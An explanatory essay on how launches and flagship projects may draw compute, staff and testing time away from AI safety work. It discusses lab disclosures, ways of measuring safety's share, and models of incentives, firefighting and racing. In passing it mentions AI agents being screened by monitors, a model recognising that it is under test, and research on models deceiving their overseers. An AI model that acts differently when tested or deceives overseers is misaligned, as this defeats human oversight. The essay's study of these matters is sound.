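# How high-profile projects draw resources away from safety work in AI organisations

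## Core safety work, high-profile projects and what counts as diversion

Companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use their resources mainly to train stronger models, run existing models for customers, and try to keep those models from causing harm. Governments similarly divide funding between national AI programmes and public bodies that test AI for dangers. Some employees and outside critics say that prominent projects take resources that safety work needed or had been promised. The organisations usually dispute this. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly a result of people using the word "diversion" for several different events.

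Most of the argument concerns compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes three competing uses: serving customers, who pay for models to answer questions or write code; capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better ways of building them; and safety research, which makes models less likely to do harm. The same chips can do any of these jobs, but only one at a time.

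Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, a Tom's Hardware article based on the documents for the company's planned stock market listing. Serving customers took $2.38 billion of that, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The larger sum includes safety research, which Anthropic puts at about 6 percent of research compute in one sample week.

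### Four scarce resources

Compute is scarce in the short run because companies order it long before they use it. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. When customer demand exceeded that capacity, the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices. The shortage extends beyond Anthropic. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to process tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) is growing by a factor of three to four a year and demand by a factor of about ten, though the two rates are hard to compare directly. A safety team that needs twice as many chips within a month will probably have to get them from another team.

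Staff are the second constraint. Anthropic told prospective investors in its prospectus that safety research competes with model development for finite compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives a figure from the same prospectus of about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Hiring takes months and newcomers have to learn the company's models and tools, so the number of people who can design a good test for dangerous behaviour is close to fixed within any one quarter.

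Testing time is the period between a model being nearly finished and going on sale. Extra money buys little of it, since some tests depend on the results of others and people have to read the output. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, The Indian Express reported. Staff may therefore still be studying one model when the next arrives. In the same document, the company acknowledged that a model may recognise that it is being tested and that some abilities may become apparent only after release, which are both reasons to want longer tests.

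Executives' attention matters because executives allocate the other three resources. At OpenAI, researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits" before they can start a project, according to a Financial Times report that The Irish Times published as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). A handful of people can consider only a limited number of requests, so each urgent matter lowers the priority of others. Attention is also the hardest of the four resources to measure because it has no obvious unit. By contrast, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists researcher headcount, the distribution of compute and the allocation of researchers' time among the figures that companies could track.

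### Core safety work and high-profile projects

Core safety work means research, testing, monitoring and security intended to stop AI systems causing serious harm, whichever product they appear in. One example is Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). The Business Times reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000. A second system reviews the records afterwards and sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.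 The work uses chips and staff time continuously, has no launch date and is invisible to customers.

A high-profile project is a launch, model, facility or programme that leaders, investors or the public watch closely. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, is a clear example. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve it after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent tests. In a memo, Altman told teams to pause or shelve work on advertising, AI shopping agents and a personal assistant named Pulse, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT*. Those were all commercial projects. A high-profile project can take resources from other products as easily as from safety work, so the code red alone is not evidence that safety work lost any.

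Some high-profile projects are not consumer products. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are working towards AI that does AI research. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, speaks of a roadmap towards "an automated researcher", and Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is to build AI that improves its own successors. This research is high-risk both because it may fail and because success would make the models harder to oversee. Government programmes also count as high-profile projects, because ministers and legislators watch a national supercomputer or a state-backed model much as investors watch a product launch. Public bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute do the equivalent of core safety work by testing advanced models for dangerous abilities.

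The line between safety and capability is blurred in places because some safety work also makes models more capable, an effect that economists and safety researchers call spillover. For example, a technique that gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully may make it both safer and easier to sell. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a strict rule under which research compute with any appreciable benefit to capability counts as capability compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err towards classifying work as capability research, and concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They want to limit capability research, so they favour a rule that companies cannot easily game. The same rule would undercount safety work if it were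 used to judge whether a company neglects safety.

A safety share also depends on the total it is measured against, so a published share means little unless the publisher states that total. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 4 percent for non-capability research, which has little effect on capability. Another 4 percent runs classifiers, automated filters that check for misuse by customers. The remainder serves customers or sits idle. Non-capability research is therefore about 6 percent of research compute but 4 percent of all compute. Counting the classifiers, which are core safety work by the definition above, raises the safety share to 8 percent of all compute. Even 8 percent may overstate safety work, since non-capability research can include narrow product work.

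### Four meanings of diversion

The simplest form of diversion is an absolute cut, such as when managers move 4 of a safety team's 10 units of compute to a product launch. Managers can also cut a team's staff by reassigning people, or its testing time by bringing a launch forward a week. Absolute cuts are the easiest form to establish because the earlier amount serves as the point of comparison. They are not always harmful, since a team that has finished a compute-heavy experiment may need less compute the following month.

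Dilution occurs when safety work's share of resources falls while the amount it receives holds steady or grows. Suppose a lab grows from 100 units of compute to 300 in a year, while safety work goes from 10 units to 15. Safety compute has grown by 50 percent, but its share of the total has fallen from 10 percent to 5 because only 5 of the 200 new units went to safety. A spokesperson who cites the growth and a critic who cites the falling share would both be telling the truth.

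Growth on this scale is common in the industry. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that spending on compute rises about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If the imaginary lab's compute kept tripling each year while safety's compute kept growing by half, safety's share would fall to 2.5 percent after two years and 1.25 percent after three, without anyone deciding to cut anything. Safety's compute would still have more than tripled over those three years. To keep its share, a safety team would have to find useful work for three times as many chips every year, and it may not be able to hire fast enough.

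Whether dilution does harm depends on how the need for safety work grows. Monitoring grows with the thing monitored: three times as many agents take roughly three times as many actions, and each one needs screening. For research the answer is less clear. Gan's model assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute and not on the amount, in which case the imaginary lab learns more slowly after its expansion than before, despite the extra 5 units. But a small team working out why models deceive their users may need good ideas far more than it needs chips. Anthropic makes a related point about its own figures, noting that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute, as Business Today reported. I̶t̶ ̶

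follows that a falling share of compute is a reason to look more closely, and is not yet proof of neglect.

A broken promise involves resources that safety work never received. Suppose managers tell a team that it will receive 20 units of compute next year, the team hires and plans accordingly, and only 12 arrive. The team has lost something even if its compute and its share of the total have both gone up. The size of the loss depends on how the promise was worded. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to one kind of safety research 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, which is much less than 20 percent of everything it would later own. Delay can do damage too, even if the company eventually delivers everything it promised. In Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers every later risk, so the earlier it is gained, the more risks it lowers.

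The last kind of diversion changes what safety staff work on, while headcount and other totals stay the same. A company moves researchers from general problems, such as whether a model will deceive its overseers, to problems specific to one product. The case of Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research at OpenAI and left for Anthropic in January 2026, shows how hard such moves are to judge. Two people familiar with the departure told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given Vallone an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Some 800 million people use the chatbot, so this work could well address serious harm and so count as core safety work. Calling it diversion would require knowing which other work Vallone's team dropped and why that work mattered more, and the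 anonymous accounts establish neither.

### Opportunity cost and the baseline problem

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up. A chip can run a safety experiment, serve a customer or train a stronger model, but it can't do more than one at a time. Gan distinguishes between taking extra safety compute from customers and taking it from capability research. In the first case, customers lose services now. In the second, better models arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time before each advance but also prolongs exposure to the risks of the models already in use.

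The harm from diverting a resource depends on how much the safety team would have gained from more of it. A safety team with too few engineers may gain almost nothing from more chips, in which case sending the chips to a product does little harm to safety work. The same team might gain a great deal from two engineers whom the product team has just borrowed.

A claim of diversion also needs a baseline, which is what safety work would otherwise have received. In a model, the economist chooses one. Gan compares every policy with a reference lab that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Nobody can observe the baseline for a real company, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether diversion occurred. In the earlier example, the lab grew from 100 units to 300 and gave safety 15. Suppose its safety staff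 could have made good use of 18 units, and that without its popular product the lab would have had only 140 units in all.

| Baseline | Safety compute under that baseline | Actual 15 units compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's amount | 10 | 5 more |
| Last year's share (10 percent of 300) | 30 | 15 fewer |
| A promise of 20 percent of the original 100 | 20 | 5 fewer |
| A promise of 20 percent of all 300 | 60 | 45 fewer |
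| What safety staff could have used well | 18 | 3 fewer |
| 10 percent of the 140 units affordable without the product | 14 | 1 more |

Companies tend to have the bottom row in mind when they defend a flagship product, since the product brings in the money that buys the chips. That baseline is also the hardest to check. Budgets, written promises and approved plans are firmer baselines because they existed before the dispute. A refused request is weaker evidence because most teams ask for more than they expect to get. The Irish Times reported that OpenAI researchers who did not work on language models often had requests for compute refused or received too little to test their ideas, so a refusal to a safety team would need to be compared with refusals to everyone else.

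In that report, ten current and former employees described resources moving over time from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. In OpenAI's reply, Chen rejected that characterisation but addressed the current allocation rather than the change, saying that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". Both accounts could be accurate, because a category can shrink and still be the largest, and research on language models can also be long-term research.

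### When a prominent project deserves priority

AI organisations can have legitimate reasons to put a high-profile project first. One is revenue, which helps to pay for research of every sort. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly seven times what it spent on serving customers. Another is that prominent products can be where the harm occurs, as with users' attachment to ChatGPT. Chen also argues that pairing research with real-world use speeds up feedback and makes the science more rigorous. This could be true of safety research as well, though a fault found after launch has already reached the public.

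A refusal can reflect scientific disagreement rather than a preference for fame. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after its leaders rejected appeals for more compute and staff, according to people close to Tworek. Tworek wanted to study how models could keep learning from new data, which is capability research. People familiar with the dispute said that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing one was more promising. Managers can also reject a safety proposal because they think another approach is more promising, and they may be right.

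To call such a choice a mistake, a critic would have to show that safety work received less than a defensible baseline, not just less than the safety team wanted, and that the team could have used the missing resources. The critic would also have to show that the lost work was worth more than what the project achieved with the same resources, including any safety work that the project's income paid for. Finally, the decision must look wrong given what the managers knew, or could have found out, at the time. Whether a harmful incident follows does not settle whether they chose well.

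Whether an early launch is justified depends largely on whose gains and losses are counted. The company keeps most of the revenue, while the harm from a serious failure would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. An early launch can therefore make sense for shareholders even if it is a mistake for everyone else.

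## What AI companies disclose about spending on safety

To test whether high-profile projects divert resources from safety work, outsiders need to know how much that work receives, and AI companies publish few figures on this. The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that safety work had taken about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. Safety's share of the research led by AI was about 12 percent.

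### One week at Anthropic

Both percentages come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much research the company's models do and how the company oversees them. The denominator is compute for AI research and development, so it excludes compute used to serve customers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo de la IA* (2026), the numerator includes work such as alignment (getting models to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its outputs) and evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do). The automated screening of Anthropic's own agents is also core safety work, but a company could reasonably record it as a running cost rather than research.

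The two percentages overlap because the figure for all research includes AI-led research. If AI-led research used 20 percent of research compute that week, its safety work would account for 2.4 of the 6 percentage points, and safety would make up 4.5 percent of the compute used for research led by people. AI-led research can't have used much more than half of research compute, because at half, its 12 percent safety share would already account for all 6 points.

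The gap may exist because people still direct the largest training runs. According to Infobae, Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a very large model. A big run led by people would add to the total behind the 6 percent figure but not to the total behind the 12 percent figure. In that case, the higher percentage would be weak evidence that AI agents favour safety projects.

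Safety's share of research compute in a single week may also differ from its share over the year, because large training runs start and stop. Imagine a lab with 100 units of research compute, of which 60 go to one large training run and 6 to safety. When the run ends, managers lend its 60 units to the team that serves customers. Safety still has 6 units, but the research total has fallen to 40, so safety's share rises from 6 percent to 15. It drops back when the next run begins. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A delay like that could temporarily raise safety's share even if no safety team received more compute.

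### Deciding which work counts as safety

Calculating the share of a company's compute that goes to safety requires sorting its computing jobs into safety and everything else. When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability compute and called its figures conservative for that reason, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The effect of this rule depends on how much of the company's research advances both about equally.

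An invented example gives a sense of the possible range. A lab has 100 units of research compute and uses them as follows:

- 2 units for studying how models represent false statements, which has no use in training
- 4 units for tests of deception, whose results help a little in training
- 5 units for a method of following instructions that helps safety and capability equally
- 9 units for reliability work that mainly improves the product but also prevents some accidents
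- 80 units for training stronger models

| Rule for counting work as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|
| It has no appreciable benefit for capability | 2 percent |
| It helps safety more than capability | 6 percent |
| It helps safety at least as much as capability | 11 percent |
| It has any benefit for safety | 20 percent |

Anthropic's treatment of ties fits the rule that gives 6 percent here. The stricter rule that Dean and Larsen propose gives 2 percent. If the lab switched from Anthropic's rule to the next looser one between two annual reports, it would seem to have nearly doubled its safety work without changing any projects.

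Companies could apply the same rule and still get different answers, since people disagree about how much a project helps capability. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that lets reasonable experts agree on a project's label even when they disagree about its real effect. They note that calling everything an AI company does "capabilities" would meet all their requirements, but they reject that option partly because they think companies should be free to use their remaining compute on safety.

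They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. This suits a rule for slowing capability research, but it would be a poor way to measure safety effort. Three researchers could spend a month reading a model's outputs and find a serious flaw while using almost no compute, so their work would not show up on a chart of chip use.

AI companies currently have no common method for measuring the share of their work that goes to safety. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledged this when it suggested that other labs publish comparable measurements, and it also warned that using AI systems to assess AI-produced work is risky. If a rival announced a safety share of 10 percent, the figure alone would not show whether the rival did more safety work than Anthropic or defined safety work differently.

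### Safety's share of all compute

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. The filing gave the cost of the company's compute for the first time, but not how much of that cost was for safety. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers. Any estimate of safety's share of the compute cost therefore has to combine the filing with the September figure.

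Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which at most 27 percent went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude, the company's family of models, took at most another 7 percent, or $640 million. That leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use. Safety's 6 percent share of that portion is about 4 percent of all compute spending. If free access cost nothing, the portion would rise to about 73 percent, and safety's share of the total to 4.4 percent. Safety compute would therefore cost roughly $355 million to $395 million for the half-year, or a little over 2 percent of revenue.

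This calculation needs three assumptions, and each could be wrong:

- The sample week was typical. It fell in July, just after the half-year that the accounts cover, and a large training run may have been starting or ending.
- The research compute in the September estimate matches the "training, research and internal use" in the accounts. Internal use could include staff running Claude for ordinary office work. If a quarter of the $5.93 billion went on that, safety's share of all compute would be about 3 percent.
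- A dollar buys the same amount of compute everywhere in the company. Anthropic pays more per unit for short-term capacity. If that capacity mostly served customers, research had a larger share of the chips than of the spending, and safety's share of chips would be slightly higher than 4 percent.

The total might also be higher if Anthropic's 6 percent excludes the filters that check customers' requests for misuse. Safety research seems to have taken around 3 to 5 percent of Anthropic's compute, with the lower half of that range depending on how much internal use was unrelated to research.

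Gan uses the same accounts and likewise puts at least 73 percent of the spending outside paying customers.

The accounts also give figures for the first half of 2025. A year later, spending on training, research and internal use had risen about fivefold, from at least $1.20 billion to at least $5.93 billion, while the cost of serving customers had risen 2.3-fold. Safety compute would also have had to grow fivefold to keep its share of research. Anthropic's 6 percent could reflect either a fall or a rise in safety's share since 2025. If the share was 10 percent then, safety compute spending has tripled even though its share has fallen. If it was 3 percent, spending has grown tenfold and the share has doubled. Without a 2025 figure, nobody outside the company can tell which is closer to the truth.

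The pressure will probably increase. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals with stated amounts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Four percent of that would be about $4 billion a year, compared with perhaps $700 million to $800 million now.

### Spending at other companies

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, found enough data to break down the spending of three developers: Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The shares below are calculated from its figures.

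| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42 percent | 45 percent | 59 percent |
| Compute for serving customers | 28 percent | 12 percent | 3 percent |
| Staff | 30 percent, including other costs | 15 percent | 23 percent |
| Other costs | Included with staff | 27 percent | 15 percent |

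The figures for the two Chinese companies are more reliable than those for Anthropic, because both companies sold shares to the public in January 2026 and had to release detailed accounts. For Anthropic, Epoch AI used projections that The Information, a news outlet, reported near the end of 2025. It counted the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training as research compute, and inferred that serving customers cost $2.7 billion from revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40 percent. Epoch AI calls these estimates somewhat speculative, but they are consistent with the later filing. They imply that serving customers accounted for 40 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, which lies between the filing's upper limits of 44 percent for the first half of 2025 and 27 percent for the first half of 2026.

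OpenAI is not in this comparison, but the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, but these payments don't show whether OpenAI used the compute to train new models, answer customers' questions or run safety tests.

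None of these breakdowns lists safety spending separately. Financial accounts sort costs by type, such as staff and computing, and count both safety and capability experiments as research. Readers can use the accounts to compare companies' overall research spending, but not to see whether a company has moved money between safety and capability research.

Anthropic appears to be unusual in publishing any figure for the share of its compute that goes to safety. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge of 2023 was about future use, not what safety teams actually received. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, still treated regular, audited reports of safety's share of compute as something for the industry to begin. A company that publishes no figure may still spend heavily on safety, but neither its critics nor its defenders can check.

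### Counting publications and staff

Research papers and blog posts are easier for outsiders to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog article from January 2026, covers 59 posts from OpenAI (2016 to 2025), 86 posts from Anthropic (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index begins in 2023. The author gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models and asked for the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Titles counted as safety if their safety probability rounded up to one. The author then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how safety's share of its publications had changed.

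Safety's share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. People in the AI safety community generally believe that Anthropic devotes more resources to safety than the other two. The author concluded that this reputation comes mostly from the period around 2023.

This is the longest record available for any of the three companies, but it is weak evidence about effort. The method counts a short blog post the same as a paper that took a year, and a title can mislead about the purpose of the research. OpenAI has only 59 posts over ten years, or about six a year, so a single post moves the annual share by about 17 percentage points on average. Comparing companies is even harder because Google DeepMind lists research papers, while the other two choose what to put on a company blog. The author acknowledges this and suggests that OpenAI sets a higher bar than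 Anthropic for what it posts.

As the author also notes, Anthropic's decline may only mean that the teams behind products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, started publishing more. If a company publishes 20 safety articles and 5 others one year, then 25 of each the next, safety's share falls from 80 percent to 50 even though the safety teams published more. Commercial secrecy can distort the count in the opposite direction, because a company that stops publishing its best training methods will seem to devote more of its research to safety.

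Publication counts also depend on permission to publish. According to the article, safety researchers its author knows at Google DeepMind seem to have more trouble getting resources or approval to publish. These are second-hand remarks from unnamed people, and the article includes no response from the company. If they are right, a low count at Google DeepMind could partly reflect publishing rules, and readers can't tell from the count alone whether the cause is those rules or a shortage of resources.

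The author recommends the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index as a much better exercise. The institute, a non-profit, has expert reviewers grade companies on their safety practices. The index covers much that a publication count cannot, such as whether a company has a plan for dangerous capabilities. But the grades reflect the quality of a company's practices and don't measure the share of its resources that goes to safety. A company could lose half its safety staff and keep its grade if its written policies were good, or improve its grade by publishing a document it already had.

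Staff counts would capture research that depends more on people than on chips. Anthropic's total of about 5,300 employees is of little use without the number who do safety work, and Epoch AI could not separate the company's staff costs from its other expenses. A safety headcount would also raise the labelling problem again, since many engineers build tools that both safety and capability teams use. A company could count each of them as a whole safety employee, half of one or none. Time records would be more precise than job titles, particularly when safety staff spend a month on a product launch without changing titles.

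### Following the share over time

None of these records can show whether a particular launch took chips or people from safety work, because that would require comparing the resources used for safety at different times. Anthropic's estimate covers only one week. Its accounts allow a comparison between two half-years but do not list safety separately, and the publication count covers several years but does not measure resources.

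Soni reported that Anthropic says it will publish its measures regularly. The company also plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations to monitor figures such as these. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if AI companies agree to slow down together. Repeated measurements would be most useful if the company kept its labelling rule fixed and did not choose the weeks itself, since it could otherwise avoid measuring the week before a big launch.

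Dean and Larsen suggest that companies disclose their compute use every two weeks, which could catch a team losing its compute for a month. Companies would log each computing job, convert different kinds of chip into a common unit and use a mixture of AI and human reviewers to classify the work. They would then publish the totals with an estimated error rate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that they had labelled as non-capability research. These projects would be chosen at random, weighted by compute, so that a company could not show only its most convincing examples. An outside auditor would check the result. Lifland says the auditor would need to check both that the compute it can see was used as claimed and that the company has no other compute it can't see.

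These proposals are mainly meant to verify a slowdown in capability research, which requires less precision than tracking safety compute. Dean and Larsen believe that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm that a company had cut capability research from 66 percent of its compute to 20 percent, as in their example. If the error is measured in points of total compute, however, it is larger than Anthropic's entire safety share, and an auditor could miss the loss of half of a company's safety compute.

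## Why visible projects win resources from preventive work

Economists and organisation researchers have described several ways that launches could take chips or staff from safety work, even when managers value safety. Rewards may favour work with visible results, fixing problems late may leave less time for preparation, or competition may push every company to hurry. Outsiders can't yet measure how often this happens in AI organisations. Most of the research deals with other industries or hypothetical companies, so it can't establish that it has happened there.

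### Rewards for work that is easy to measure

A launch has a date, a revenue figure and news coverage. When safety work succeeds, often nothing happens, and it is hard to tell whether the work or luck was responsible. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in jobs where an employer can measure one part of the work but not another. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

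In the model, effort is a burden to the worker, who adds effort to each task until the burden of a little more equals the reward for it. When two tasks compete for the same time and energy, effort on one makes effort on the other more burdensome.

A simple case shows the effect. An engineer puts effort a into launch work and effort b into safety work, at a personal cost of ½a² + ½b² + kab. The number k measures how strongly the two tasks compete. The engineer receives α for each unit of launch effort and β for each unit of safety effort, counting promotion and recognition as well as pay. A little more launch effort costs a + kb, which the engineer sets equal to α. A little more safety effort costs b + ka, which the engineer sets equal to β. Solving the two equations gives:

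a = (α − kβ) / (1 − k²)

b = (β − kα) / (1 − k²)

With k at 0.5 and the safety reward β fixed at 1, a rising launch reward has these effects:

| Launch reward (α) | Launch effort (a) | Safety effort (b) | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

Safety effort falls to zero even though its reward never changes. The engineer also works harder overall, so a manager who watched only hours or launches would think the higher launch reward had worked. To bring safety effort back to 0.67 without lowering the launch reward, the company would have to raise the safety reward to 1.5.

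That remedy works only if the employer can measure safety effort. If it can't, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the only way to encourage the unmeasured task through pay is to reward the measured one less. Suppose the safety reward of 1 comes entirely from the engineer's own interest in the work, the company can measure launch work exactly, and each unit of either kind of effort is worth 2 to the company. By their formula, a launch reward of 1 gives the company and the engineer the largest combined gain, 2.67. A manager who ignored safety would set the launch reward at 2, the full value of launch effort, and the combined gain would fall to 2.

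In the extreme case, the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, if the worker can swap effort freely between tasks, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. This holds even when the employer can measure the other task well. The proof assumes that people are willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

The theory also fits some pay patterns in other industries. Fast-food franchisees in the United States kept at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically received no bonus tied to sales or profit. A franchisee who runs down a store loses part of its resale value, but a salaried manager with a sales bonus could run it down at the company's expense. These comparisons do not rule out other reasons for the difference in pay.

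Employers can also divide tasks between jobs differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, and offer strong bonuses only to the first. A separate safety team applies this principle, since its members do not have to choose between working on a launch and running a safety experiment. But the executives who divide chips and staff between teams still have to choose between launches and safety work, and investors can judge them more easily on revenue than on accidents avoided.

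The model may therefore describe executives at AI companies better than researchers, who often have little say over how much compute they get. Even for executives, its effect could be weaker than in the example. Leaders who own shares lose money if a serious accident damages the company, and some people take safety jobs because they care about the outcome, which raises β without any bonus.

The value of k is also uncertain. Launch work may make safety work easier if, for example, it produces tools for recording what a model does that help both product engineers and safety researchers. In that case k is negative, and a higher launch reward increases safety effort instead of reducing it. At a k of −0.5, raising the launch reward from 1 to 2 increases safety effort from 2 to 2.67.

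### Late repairs that displace early work

Managers can agree that early work is valuable, reward it fairly and still fail to get it done. Repenning (2001), in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*, set out to explain why. "Firefighting" here means moving engineers at short notice to fix problems that a company discovers late in a product's development. Repenning's explanation is that repairs to one product cause the next product's problems. At an AI company the sequence might run as follows:

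1. Three weeks before the launch of model A, testers find a serious fault.
2. Managers move staff to the repair. These people had been designing tests and monitoring tools for model B, which is not due for months.
3. Model A launches on time and in better condition, so the decision looks right.
4. Model B reaches its final stage with fewer tests and tools ready, and its faults come to light late.
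5. Managers take staff from early work on model C to repair model B.

Repenning's simulated company launches one product a year and spends two years on each, so it always has one product in early development and another in design and testing. The early phase has 180 tasks and the later one 1,500. Staff can complete 3,600 tasks a year. If they finish all the early work, 18.75 percent of design tasks go wrong and need redoing, compared with 75 percent if they skip it. When the company is short of staff, it gives priority to the product closest to launch.

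Repeated tasks can go wrong again, so the total design work is 1,500 tasks divided by the proportion that succeed. With full preparation, that is about 1,850 tasks, or about 2,030 including 180 for early work on the next product, which is well within the company's capacity. Without preparation, the design work alone would take 6,000 tasks. Staff would spend the whole year on repairs, launch a faulty product and have no time to prepare the next one, which would have the same 75 percent failure rate. The same company with the same staff can remain in either condition indefinitely.

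Repenning then tested what would move the company from the good condition to the bad one. In a fuller version of the simulation, where testing takes time, he raised the workload for one year and then returned it to normal. After a 20 percent increase, the company skipped some early work but recovered over the following years. After a 25 percent increase, it never recovered, and early work kept shrinking and faults kept increasing even with the workload back to normal.

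The difference arises from a tipping point. In Repenning's simplified model, a company that completes 60 percent of its early work one year completes about 70 percent the next and almost 95 percent the year after. A company that completes only 40 percent completes about 25 percent the next year and keeps declining. The more fully a company uses its staff, the smaller the shock needed to push it past the tipping point. Repenning therefore recommends keeping some staff time free and stopping troubled projects early rather than hoping they will catch up.

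*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why managers often don't notice the decline and change course, drawing on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, semiconductors and oil. Cutting maintenance or training increases output at once, but the damage takes months or years to show, and by then managers tend to blame the staff.

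In one example, managers press staff for the equivalent of six more hours of productive work per person each week. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and idle time, and four by skipping training and improvement work. The managers see the full six-hour gain and conclude that staff had been slacking. They overestimate the benefit of their pressure by a factor of three, and the apparent success encourages them to apply more.

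Repenning and Sterman found that most organisations reward people who rescue a troubled project over people who prevent the trouble. Rescuers win promotion and then favour others like themselves. Staff also learn to hide problems. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress review the "liars' club" because each of them hid faults, hoping that a colleague's would come out first and give them time to catch up.

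AI companies only partly resemble the company in Repenning's simulation. Anthropic has told investors that its model releases overlap, as the simulated products do. But the simulated company has a fixed workforce and a fixed launch date, whereas AI companies are growing quickly, can use AI agents for some early work and can postpone a release. A growing company is still at risk if its number of projects grows just as fast. Repenning and Sterman developed their theory from two improvement programmes at one carmaker and later found similar patterns elsewhere, but their cases do not show how common the trap is among companies.

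The theory fits some kinds of safety work better than others. Failing to build a new test may cause trouble at the next launch, but skipping research on ways that much stronger models might deceive their overseers may cause none for several launches, so managers would see no repairs to alert them. Repairs can also be core safety work. If safety staff stop preparing for model B to fix a dangerous fault in model A, the amount of safety work has not fallen, but they will be less prepared for model B.

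### Competition between companies

Both mechanisms can operate inside a company that has no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model in which rivalry alone is enough to make developers cut precautions. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

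Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

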